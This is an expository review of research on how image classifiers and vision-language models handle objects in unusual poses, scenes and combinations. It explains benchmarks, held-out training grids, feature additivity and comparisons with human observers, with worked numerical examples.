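Here x_i and x′_i are the two pictures in pair i, y_i and y′_i are their correct labels, and the bracket counts as 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Take four invented pairs:

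| Correct labels | Network's labels | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| wolf, elephant | wolf, elephant | 1 |
| cat, frog | cat, cat | 0 |
| bear, turtle | bear, turtle | 1 |
| tiger, lizard | wolf, lizard | 0 |

This network is right on six of the eight pictures, or 75%, but its CSS is 50%. Scoring by pairs is useful for detecting networks that ignore order. Such a network would give both pictures in a pair the same label, so it could be right on half of the pictures but would have a CSS of zero. Random guessing would give a CSS of 1/81, or about 1.2%.

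The 86 pretrained networks in the study varied enormously, even when their accuracy on ImageNet was similar:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel regions | 61.3% | 5.5% |

The best networks came close to the score of people who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second. With only 72 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 61% is about 11 points, so the ranking of the top few networks is uncertain. The gap between the two ViT-B/16 networks is far too large to be due to chance.

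Some of that gap could arise because the anagrams look like paintings, which a network trained only on photographs might fail to recognize however they are arranged. To see what the features represented, Doshi and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made of the same squares with pairs showing the same animal. In ResNet-50, which had a CSS of 16.7%, pairs that shared squares had more similar features than pairs that shared an animal, right up to the last layer. In a version of EVA-CLIP with a CSS of 77.8%, shared squares affected similarity in the early layers but made no difference by the end. ResNet-50's low score therefore seems to reflect a reliance on local features.

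Doshi and colleagues also tested how DINOv2 uses attention, the mechanism through which patches of the image exchange information in a vision transformer. They restricted attention in one layer at a time, without retraining the network. When each patch could receive information only from patches one or two steps away, the CSS fell sharply, especially when the restriction was in the middle layers. When each patch could receive information only from patches farther away, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 evidently needs to relate distant parts to solve the anagrams. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

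This explains how DINOv2 succeeds, but not why it learned to do so. Doshi and colleagues credit the training method, since the top networks had learned from images without labels or from images with text. However, these networks were also trained on different images from the label-trained one, and nobody compared the training methods using the same network and data.

Training on repainted images, adversarial training and keeping only the most active units in each layer all made networks favour shape over texture more, but had little or no effect on the CSS. This preference is usually measured with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, so a network can score higher simply by getting worse at recognising elephant skin. Repainting and adversarial training had also failed to help with new poses in OOD-CV.

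### What convolutional networks can learn

Before anagrams were used as tests, researchers disagreed about whether convolutional networks could use an object's overall shape at all. These networks slide small filters across the image, and later layers combine the results over wider areas. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two early convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19. In one experiment, they disrupted the overall shape of objects but preserved local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers altered the contour locally but preserved the overall shape, people had no difficulty and the networks failed. The researchers concluded that the networks have "no access to global object shapes".

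In another experiment, Baker and colleagues filled the silhouettes of objects with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the texture of a golf ball. VGG-19's top five guesses included the correct shape for seven of 20 manufactured objects but only one of 20 animals.

Farahat and colleagues tested what such networks can learn when they have to. They trained a network whose features each covered a small region, as little as 11 pixels across, and froze it. They then trained a second network on top that could combine those features across the whole image. In one version the features stayed in place, and in another the team shuffled their positions in the same way for every image. Shuffling features instead of pixels leaves each local feature intact and adds no artificial edges from cutting up the image. A fixed shuffle also removes no information, but it separates neighbouring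 features, so small filters can no longer relate them easily.

The effect depended on the training images. For hand-drawn sketches, which have outlines but no texture, adding the second network greatly raised accuracy when the features were small, and shuffling removed part of that gain. For animal photographs and ImageNet, the gain was small, and shuffling the features eliminated it. A second network that could not combine neighbouring positions helped only slightly, so the benefit did not come from the extra layers alone. Shuffling the features only at test time severely reduced accuracy on sketches but had a fairly weak effect on animal photographs.

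The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Baker and colleagues examined what networks trained on photographs use, and said that whether training could teach them shape was a separate question. A tiger's stripes are usually enough to identify it in a photograph, so a network can do well without learning its shape, whereas a sketch shows little besides the outline. Even within ImageNet, Farahat and colleagues found that shuffling impaired recognition of some classes much more than others, which fits the difference Baker and colleagues saw between manufactured objects and animals.

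"No access" is therefore too strong a claim about convolutional networks in general. But Farahat and colleagues also found that their networks learned arrangement only up to an intermediate scale, which does not show that the networks learned whole-object shape. Researchers can control what a network has to learn more tightly by holding out chosen combinations during training. Some architectures also represent parts explicitly instead of relying on the network to learn arrangement from data.

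### Moving objects within a scene

An object's surroundings give clues to what it is. A small grey blur beside a keyboard, for example, is probably a mouse. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) measured how much such clues help people and networks. People saw a photograph for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the object at a location marked by a box. The team designed the main network, CATNet, with one stream for the object and another for the whole picture, and trained it only on intact photographs.

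With everything outside the box hidden, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. It multiplied CATNet's accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest and by 1.05 for the largest. A test that moves small objects will therefore tend to find larger effects of context than one that moves large ones.

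Zhang and colleagues also tested the arrangement of an object's surroundings. They cut each photograph into pieces and shuffled all but the piece containing the object. People were as accurate with four pieces as with the intact photograph, but less accurate with 16 or 64. CATNet's accuracy changed only with 64 pieces, so it was less sensitive than people to how the surroundings were arranged.

Zhang and colleagues also cut objects out and pasted them into other photographs. Both people and CATNet did worse when the new scene was of the wrong kind than when the object had no surroundings. For small objects, a new scene of the right kind helped less than the original photograph, at least for people, perhaps because of unnatural edges or wrong relative sizes. A fair test should therefore compare strange pasted scenes with suitable pasted scenes, because comparing them with the original photographs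 would mix the effects of context and pasting. Averaged over this experiment, people scored 43%, CATNet 44%, and two existing networks, DeepLab and YOLOv3, 39% and 19%. These scores are less informative than the changes between conditions, because people could type any word while the networks chose among 55 labels.

Rendering scenes avoids the need to paste objects into images. For *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built household scenes in a game engine, where the same mug can sit in its usual place, float in the air, appear beside objects it is rarely found with or be too large. A tester can make each change separately to see which one causes the errors.

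Inserting one object can also change which other objects a network detects and how it labels them. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant at different positions in a photograph of a living room and tested an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and changed a chair's label to couch.

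To measure how often this happened, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. They compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the boxes' average overlap fell below 0.5. By that measure, 20.6% of positions were affected, though many of these changes are unsurprising because the pasted object overlapped an original object. The figure was 6.7% among positions where the pasted object covered no more than a fifth of any original object, and 4.5% where it covered no part of one, so effects at a distance did occur but were much rarer than the overall figure suggests.

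Copying an object to another place in its own photograph also produced errors, so unfamiliar combinations such as an elephant and a sofa are not the only cause. In one case, a cow's foot was labelled a "remote" when it was near a television. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several mechanisms. A detector usually discards boxes that overlap a more confident one, so hiding one object can make the detector keep a box it had previously discarded, which can then affect detections further away. The features for an object also depend on pixels around it. In one image, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. The label was still wrong when everything outside the cat's box was blanked, but it changed to "cat" when the pixels inside the box that were not part of the cat were blanked too. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

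### Vision-language models and unlikely scenes

Testers of a vision-language model can keep the same picture and change the question. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present and replaced the object in each without changing the correct answer. When the answer was yes, the new object fitted the scene less well, so "baseball bat" became "vehicle" for a baseball field. When the answer was no, the new object fitted better, so "truck" became "sheep" for a rural scene with a cow. On F1, a measure that combines missed objects and false reports, four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones.

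Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the pictures were identical. But the questions were about different objects, and an unexpected object may also be smaller or more hidden than an expected one. In their larger test, ORIC-Bench, the objects that were present came from the smaller half of those in each picture. The team gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and kept smaller objects that it wrongly predicted would be absent, so a model that relied on the same expectations would fail these questions by design.

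GPT-5 scored 78.6 on ORIC-Bench, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 79.6. Both answered yes less than half the time, although yes was correct for half the questions, so they missed objects that were present more often than they reported objects that were absent. Two object detectors, which mark objects without writing an answer, scored about 72, so part of the difficulty is probably visual.

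Image generators can produce scenes that are hard to find in photographs. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), Lin, Su and colleagues generated strange pictures, such as a boat in a bathroom or a burning ice cube, and wrote six multiple-choice questions for each. They tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. The paper's main measure scores each picture by its worst-answered question. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on ordinary pictures and 60.0% on the strange ones, where people scored 96.0%.

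Because this measure requires correct answers to all six questions, it magnifies small changes in accuracy per question. If errors on the six questions were independent, scores of 86.1% and 60.0% would correspond to about 97.5% and 91.8% accuracy per question, a drop of roughly 6 points instead of 26. GPT-4.1 scored between 59% and 62% for unusual settings, attributes, sizes and physics, and 45% for objects in an impossible state or use.

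The results are much worse on questions whose answers themselves contradict expectation. Lin and colleagues picked these out by hand, and each has five options, so guessing would give 20%:

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 46.0% | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| What colour is it? | 35.0% | 31.0% | 46.0% |
| How many are there? | 41.7% | 39.6% | 56.3% |
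| Is the object counterintuitive? | 30.9% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| How are the objects related? | 45.7% | 30.5% | 60.0% |
| Which description fits the oddity? | 71.6% | 55.6% | 20.4% |

GPT-4.1 has the best overall score of the three, 45.0%, only because of the last row. The percentages imply 711 questions, 162 of them in that row. Without those, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would lead GPT-4.1 by about 45% to 37%. Only 48 questions are about number, so differences of ten points there mean little.

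Some errors come from a bias toward certain answer positions and are unrelated to the pictures. GPT-4.1 chose option A about twice as often as option E, even after adjustment for where the correct answers were. The comparison with ordinary pictures also has a weakness, because models can score highly on that set's commonsense questions from general knowledge alone. When Lin and colleagues replaced the pictures with noise, the models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly on average.

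### Seeing or expecting

If a model reports four legs on a five-legged dog, it may have failed to see the extra leg, or it may have answered from what it knows about dogs. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses models' wrong answers to distinguish these two causes. It introduces 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was a majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

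When the models erred on altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced that number about a third of the time. The share was still 74% when the models had to supply the number themselves, so expectation clearly influences the answers. Counting ability also matters, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

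Models had more trouble with missing parts than with extra ones. They gave the usual number of parts for about two-thirds of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. A test that only adds parts would therefore miss the harder cases. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), for instance, tested leg counting by adding one leg to each of 91 birds and mammals.

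Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the expectation. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the expectation must come from recognising the parrot in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures were altered. Reasoning at length before answering added 3.8 points in the four open models they tested this way. The main results, including those for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, come from models with reasoning switched off, so these results may understate what the models can do.

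The paper argues that the models have the visual evidence but underuse it. In two models, attention to the relevant parts was higher when answers were correct, by 35% in one and 20% in the other. Artificially increasing that attention raised accuracy by 3.3 points across the 14 open models, using the best of 12 settings for each. This supports the argument only weakly, because the drop to be explained is 42 points. The remaining errors could start in the vision encoder. An encoder trained on many four-legged dogs might produce much the same features for a dog with five legs, so the language model would receive little sign of the extra leg. Expectation would still cause the error, but by affecting the encoder's features rather than how the language model uses them.

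*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the object is in the picture or what colour it usually is. A model that answers "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second has distinguished the pictured colour from the usual one. A model that answers "red" to both could have lost the pictured colour at any stage. A tester could find out where by training a simple classifier to read the colour, or the number of legs, directly from the encoder's features.

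## Training on some combinations and testing on the rest

Most tests of unseen poses use networks whose training pictures the testers did not choose, so nobody can be certain which poses were new to the networks. Experimenters can instead choose every training picture and start the network from random weights, which ensures that any pose they withhold is new to it. They can also train a second network on a set that differs in one respect, and attribute a difference in accuracy to that change.

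### Holding out cells of a grid

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, arranged pictures in a square grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. One of their datasets has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, from which they used six kinds of vehicle at six azimuths. Another, which they rendered themselves, shows five car models in street scenes, with azimuths from the front of the car to its side divided into five ranges of 18 degrees.

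1. Choose one cell from every row and every column, and keep all its pictures for the test.
2. From the remaining cells, choose some for training, so that each category and each viewpoint occurs equally often.
3. Draw the same total number of training pictures however many cells there are.

Because of the first step, training includes every car and every viewpoint, and only the combinations in the test are new. The training pictures may not show a Ford Thunderbird from the side, but they do show other cars from that angle. The third step separates the effect of variety from that of quantity. The rendered dataset always had 3,400 training pictures, so each cell had 340 when there were 10 cells and 170 when there were 20.

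The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues scored them by the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so 90% on one task and 40% on the other gives √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. As the number of training cells grew, this score rose substantially on the held-out cells. It fell somewhat on new pictures from the training cells, presumably because the network had fewer examples of each cell. Testing only on those pictures would have made the more varied training set look worse.

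Adding cells also tends to add viewpoints close to the held-out ones, which alone could explain the gain. Madan and colleagues tested this by starting with the closest cells and adding increasingly distant ones, and accuracy on the held-out cells still rose.

These are mild tests of an unseen pose, though. With 20 training cells, each rendered car lacked only one 18-degree range of azimuths, so every held-out azimuth was within 18 degrees of one that the network had seen for the same car. The rotation between an upright truck and an overturned one is much larger.

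### Separate networks and specialised neurons

Features that identify a car should stay the same when the viewpoint changes, while features that identify the viewpoint should stay the same when the car changes. Madan and colleagues compared a single network that did both tasks with a pair of networks that did one each. The single network used the same convolutional layers for both tasks and branched only at the end. It did as well as the pair or slightly better on new pictures from the training cells, but the pair did much better on the held-out cells with all five network designs tested. Networks that branched earlier performed between these two.

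The pair has twice as many neurons (units that each produce one number per picture) as the single network, but this doesn't explain the gap. A pair at a quarter of the usual width still beat a single network at four times the usual width, which had eight times as many neurons.

To see what the neurons were doing, Madan and colleagues scaled each neuron's average activity in every cell of the grid to lie between 0 and 1. They then found the category that activated it most. Let â be its average activity for that category, ā its average for all the others, and a_j its activity for the preferred category from viewpoint j. Its selectivity S, invariance I and specialisation Γ are

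S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

I = 1 − (max_j a_j − min_j a_j)

Γ = √(S × I)

Here are two invented neurons that both prefer the Thunderbird:

| Activity from three viewpoints | Average for other cars | S | I | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Both are selective, but only the first would help much in recognising the car from a new direction. The same formulas apply to neurons that prefer a viewpoint, with category and viewpoint swapped.

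In the last convolutional layer, the median Γ rose with the number of training cells and was higher in the pairs than in the single networks. The differences were much larger in invariance than in selectivity. Accuracy on the held-out cells followed the same pattern as Γ, so specialised neurons may explain the accuracy. Madan and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and more varied training could raise both Γ and accuracy without one causing the other.

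The network's design matters too. The final pooling step of a ResNet-18 averages each feature over the whole image. In a version of the experiment with handwritten digits at nine positions, removing this step lowered the network's accuracy at naming digits in held-out positions to the baseline.

### Fifty airplanes

Many objects in real photograph collections are missing views across far more than 18 degrees of azimuth. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Avi Cooper and colleagues studied such objects by training networks to tell 50 individual airplanes apart. Some airplanes appeared in every pose, and the others only in a narrow band of poses. Within a band, one of the three angles could take any value, while the other two stayed within 6 to 14 degrees of fixed values. One band covers about half a percent of the full range of the three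 angles. The test used the partly seen airplanes in all the remaining poses, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

Cooper and colleagues varied the number of fully seen airplanes from 10 to 40, and always trained on 4,000 renders of each airplane. They ran the whole series with ResNet-18, and parts of it with DenseNet-121, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. They also used 50 cars, and 50 angular block figures like those in mental rotation experiments. They repeated each experiment five times, each time with a new random choice of fully seen objects.

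The networks reached 100% accuracy on new renders in the poses they had trained on. Accuracy on the partly seen objects in new poses rose with the number of fully seen objects, even when these were airplanes and the partly seen ones were block figures. But the gain was almost entirely in poses that look like in-plane rotations of those in the narrow band. Accuracy stayed at chance or below in the poses that Cooper and colleagues class as non-generalizable.

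They described this pattern with a formula that scores a new pose θ against the seen poses s. Let φ be the angle of the single turn that leads from s to θ, e the axis of that turn and c the camera's line of sight, with both e and c of length one. The two main terms are

A(θ) = max_s (1 − φ/180°)

E(θ) = max_s |c · e|

A is high when a small rotation is enough to reach a pose seen in training. The product c · e is the cosine of the angle between the rotation axis and the line of sight, so E is 1 for an in-plane rotation of any size and 0 if every axis is perpendicular to the line of sight.

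Suppose training showed an airplane in two poses, and the test shows it side-on with its nose pointing straight up:

| Seen pose | Turn that leads to the test pose | 1 − φ/180° | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, side-on | 90° about the line of sight | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Nose up, 30° away from side-on | 30° about the vertical | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Each term is the highest value in its own column, so A = 0.83 and E = 1.00, and the formula predicts success. If training had included only the level, side-on pose and the test showed the airplane level but facing the camera, A would be 0.50 and E would be 0.

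E is a rough measure of whether a new pose shows the same surfaces. A half-turn about an axis 30 degrees off the line of sight has an E of 0.87, even though it moves the camera 60 degrees around the object. The full formula can correct for this because it passes each term through an S-shaped curve, which can reduce all but the highest values to nearly zero. It also includes two terms for poses with a similar outline, such as an airplane viewed from above and from below. These are A and E recomputed after giving every seen pose a half-turn.

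With 40 fully seen objects, the sum of the four terms had a correlation above 0.8 with accuracy across poses in every experiment. Cooper and colleagues chose the twelve constants in the curves to maximise this correlation, so it measures how well the formula fits these results, and the formula might predict a new experiment less well. A more informative result is that, as they added fully seen objects, E alone predicted accuracy better and A alone predicted it worse, so the extra objects contributed mainly in-plane rotation.

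Starting with a network pretrained on ImageNet or halving the number of pictures hardly changed the pattern. Randomly rotating the training pictures gave high accuracy on the in-plane poses, which is unsurprising because it put those poses into the training set.

They also measured invariance in the layer before the output. If a neuron's average activity for an object is s over the narrow band and g over a set of other poses, its score is

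δ = 1 − |(g − s) / (g + s)|

Activities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two sets of poses give an invariance score of 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.29. The average includes only cases where activity is strong in both sets, because a neuron that never responds would otherwise look perfectly invariant. Scores were higher for the poses to which the networks generalised, and they rose with accuracy. Within each experiment, the scores for fully and partly seen objects mostly differed by no more than about 0.1.

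Cooper and colleagues explain this through shared features. A neuron might learn from the fully seen airplanes to respond to an engine in many poses, and would then also respond to the other airplanes' engines. Their data fit this account but don't test it directly, since they used the formula they had fitted to accuracy to determine which poses counted as generalizable.

The results for the fully seen airplanes suggest why the gain does not extend beyond in-plane rotations. The networks recognised these airplanes from every direction, yet their neurons had lower invariance scores for the out-of-plane poses of these airplanes too. The networks apparently used different neurons for different sides of an airplane, which would leave little to transfer to an airplane whose other sides they had never seen.

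Cooper and colleagues suspect that hidden surfaces are the underlying difficulty. They argue that the failure must come from how networks learn, because networks trained on every object in every pose could tell them all apart. This doesn't quite follow. If every training picture of an airplane shows its top, the pictures may not contain enough information for any learning method to tell its underside from 49 others.

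### Learning a rotation from other classes

Rotating an image in its plane hides no part of the object, so it gives a cleaner test of whether a network can learn a transformation from some classes and apply it to another. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, rotated handwritten digits to evenly spaced angles. They left out the upright images of one digit, such as 5, and trained on all the other images.

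With eight angles, a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a plain multilayer network were almost as accurate on new pictures of the kind they had trained on as on the training pictures themselves. They did considerably worse on the upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help, but using more angles did.

Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, training a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new picture from its similarity to each training picture. The network's design fixes the measure of similarity in advance. Take two digits labelled +1 and −1, each at every angle, and place the pictures around a ring so that the labels alternate. If the similarity of two pictures depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, the error on one missing picture is

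error = (1/λ_N) / mean(1/λ)

Each λ is an eigenvalue of the table of similarities and gives the strength of one wave pattern around the ring. The eigenvalue λ_N belongs to the fastest wave, which alternates at every step, as the labels do. The prediction has the right sign when the error is below 1.

The smallest case has four pictures, a 5 and a 3 that each appear upright and upside down, with the upright 5 missing. Let s be the similarity between the two poses of one digit and d the similarity between pictures of different digits. The eigenvalues are then 1 + s + 2d, 1 − s (twice) and 1 + s − 2d, the last of which is λ_N. Two invented sets of similarities lead to opposite results:

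| s | d | Error | Prediction for the missing 5 (correct label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.62 | +0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.01 | −1.01 |

In the second row, the network mistakes the upright 5 for a 3. Both training sets show equally well how a 3 changes when it is turned upside down, but the network doesn't use this information, and its prediction depends only on which pictures look alike. The error shrinks when the classes are easier to tell apart, which raises λ_N, or when the angles are closer together, which raises the average in the denominator. The network therefore succeeds when the missing picture has near neighbours of the right class.

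The formula also matched the behaviour of networks of ordinary width fairly well, except for a convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image at the end. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that is not already built into their design. If they are right, a class with few photographs gains little from the variety of poses in other classes.

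This is hard to reconcile with the airplane results, where increasing the number of fully seen objects improved recognition of the others after in-plane rotations, including large ones. One possible reason is that the theory keeps the measure of similarity fixed, while real networks change their features during training. Cooper and colleagues attribute the airplane gain to learned features. Another possible reason is that the networks had only nine other digits to learn from, compared with up to 40 airplanes. Repeating the digit experiment with different numbers of fully seen classes would help decide between these explanations.

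### Variety and quantity

The grid works for any two properties, such as colour and shape. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives each property n values and lets each value appear in k combinations during training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained ResNet-50 from scratch on several datasets, including coloured digits, simple 3D shapes and animals against different backgrounds. With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost perfect on the combinations it had seen. On unseen combinations, its accuracy at naming digits fell by around 78%, but its accuracy at identifying orientation in a dataset of flat, irregular shapes fell by only 3%.

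Uselis and colleagues then quadrupled the number of training pictures without adding combinations, and accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. This result is less striking than it sounds, because k was 1, so each training digit came in only one colour. The network could identify every training digit by its colour, and this would have kept working however many pictures were added. A test on photographs of real objects is more convincing, because k was 2 and extra pictures still didn't help.

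Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones, even with the number of pictures fixed. On 60,000 coloured digits, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours to 95.1% when it appeared in eight. For a vision transformer, it rose from 71.0% to 94.5%. The irregular shapes were harder, and ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% on them even with 13 of 14 colours per shape. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the test combinations to choose the best point in training.

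Uselis and colleagues describe three phases, which are stages of increasing variety in the training set and not stages in the training of one network:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe | Features | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Entangled | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Partly additive | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Strongly additive | Above 90% on most datasets |

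The probe is a simple classifier trained on pictures of all combinations to predict a property from the finished network's features. In the middle phase, the features contain information about shape and colour even for combinations absent from the network's training, but the network's own classifier often gets those combinations wrong. So a successful probe is weak evidence that a model can use the same information on an unfamiliar combination.

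### When features add up

Features are additive when those for an object in a pose are the sum of one part for the object and one for the pose:

f(object, pose) = u(object) + v(pose)

Uselis and colleagues prove that if features have this form, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to handle all the others. To see why, take three vehicles from three directions and a single feature, with the unseen combinations left blank:

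| | Front | Side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 5 | 7 | ? |
| Car | ? | 4 | 8 |
| Bus | 9 | ? | 15 |

From the side, the truck scores 3 more than the car, so the rear of the truck must score 8 + 3 = 11 and the front of the car must score 5 − 3 = 2. The bus scores 4 more than the truck from the front, so its side view scores 7 + 4 = 11. The rear of the truck and the side of the bus both score 11, so one feature can't distinguish them. This is why the proof also requires enough independent features (five dimensions for this grid).

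The choice of combinations matters as well as their number. In the proof, the combinations form a chain that links every row and column. Suppose there were instead four vehicles and four directions, with trucks and cars seen only from the front and side, and buses and vans only from the rear and above. Each vehicle and each direction would still appear in two combinations, but nothing would connect the two halves of the grid, so the rear of the truck could have any score. A photograph collection could have this problem if it showed some kinds of object only from one set of directions and other kinds only from another.

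The proof also assumes additive features. In the experiments, networks became strongly additive only after training on more than 75% of the combinations, so a network trained on only two combinations per value would probably lack the features the proof relies on. Additivity is a stronger assumption for pose than for colour, because it requires that turning a truck to show its rear changes its features by the same amount as turning a bus does, although different surfaces come into view.

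In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what features must look like for a linear classifier to work on every combination. They require the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. For properties with two values and standard training, they prove that the features must be additive and that changes in different properties must shift the features in perpendicular directions. They acknowledge that the strict requirement of identical probabilities may hold only approximately in practice.

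They then measured how close existing encoders come, using

R² = 1 − (squared distance from the features to the sum of their parts) / (squared distance from the features to their average)

with both distances summed over all pictures. A score of 1 means perfectly additive. Encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on three datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The parts for different properties were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, while the figure for an untrained encoder was 0.32. So these encoders have some of the structure but are well short of the ideal.

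A linear classifier trained on 10% of the combinations also did better on new ones when the encoder had a higher R², though these were not necessarily new to the encoder. In the earlier study by Uselis and colleagues, CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. The pretrained encoders consistently beat a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they too improved when the classifier was trained on more combinations.

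### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that a lack of variety can cause failures on new poses even when pictures are plentiful. They can't show how often it causes them in a large model, whose training set may contain millions of kinds of object in an unknown mixture of poses. Their percentages don't apply to such models either, because telling 50 airplanes apart is harder than recognising an airplane, and coloured digits are much simpler than street scenes.

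Evidence that large networks show the same patterns is mixed so far. If they behaved like the networks trained on airplanes, out-of-plane rotations should cause far more errors than in-plane ones. Abbas and Deny tested 38 pretrained classifiers and found that out-of-plane rotations were only slightly harder for most of them. Large photograph collections probably contain enough oblique and tilted views to reduce the difference, and naming a category is an easier task. Cooper and colleagues note that their results cover only fairly small networks that learned from labels.

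Even the amount of variety in a large image collection is hard to measure. Uselis and colleagues counted noun-adjective pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never occurred. This method works for pairs like "melted apple" but would be much less informative about poses, because people who caption a picture of a truck seldom mention which side is showing.

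## Comparing a model with human observers

A network can get an image wrong because the image contains too little information to identify the object, as with a painting seen edge-on. Testing people on the same images can rule out this explanation. If people can name an overturned truck that the network gets wrong, the image contains enough information and the network failed to use it. If people fail too, the image may still contain enough information, because a network may use fine details that people miss. People's accuracy also depends on how long they look and how they have to answer, so a claim of "human-level" accuracy means little unless it states those conditions.

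### The effect of viewing time

Abbas and Deny's test of 38 networks had no human baseline. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues added one in *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* (2025). They collected 3D models of 51 kinds of object, such as a cannon and a crib, and rendered each in 180 random rotations without a background. They had EfficientNet-L2, the most robust network in the earlier test, label the renders. For each object they kept an upright picture, a rotated one that EfficientNet labelled correctly and a rotated one that it got wrong. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six of the objects, so those had only two pictures each, and the total was 147.

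Each question offered two names, the correct one and a wrong one from EfficientNet's guesses, such as "matchstick" for one picture of a stretcher. Of the 24 observers, half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering coloured noise then covered the picture for half a second, and the observers chose a name in their own time. Later they saw the same pictures again with no time limit and both names on the screen, and took 2 seconds on average. Nobody saw the same object in more than one pose. The team gave the same questions to five vision networks, which answered with whichever name had the higher score.

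| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With no time limit, rotation did not measurably change people's accuracy, so the rotated pictures contain enough information to choose the right name. The networks' accuracy dropped by 32.5 points, about two-thirds of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. The best of the five networks, SWAG, scored 70.1% on rotated objects.

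At 40 ms, people did about as badly as the networks on rotated objects. But they also made errors on upright objects, which the networks recognised almost perfectly, so a brief glance doesn't simply make a person perform like a network. The improvement from 150 ms to unlimited viewing is hard to interpret, because with unlimited time the observers were seeing the pictures for the second time and could compare them with the two names as they looked. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier look to have had a negligible benefit. Neither problem affects the comparison between 40 and 150 ms.

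Seven vision-language models answered the same questions. Six replied in text, while SigLIP chose the name whose features best matched the picture's.

| Model | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

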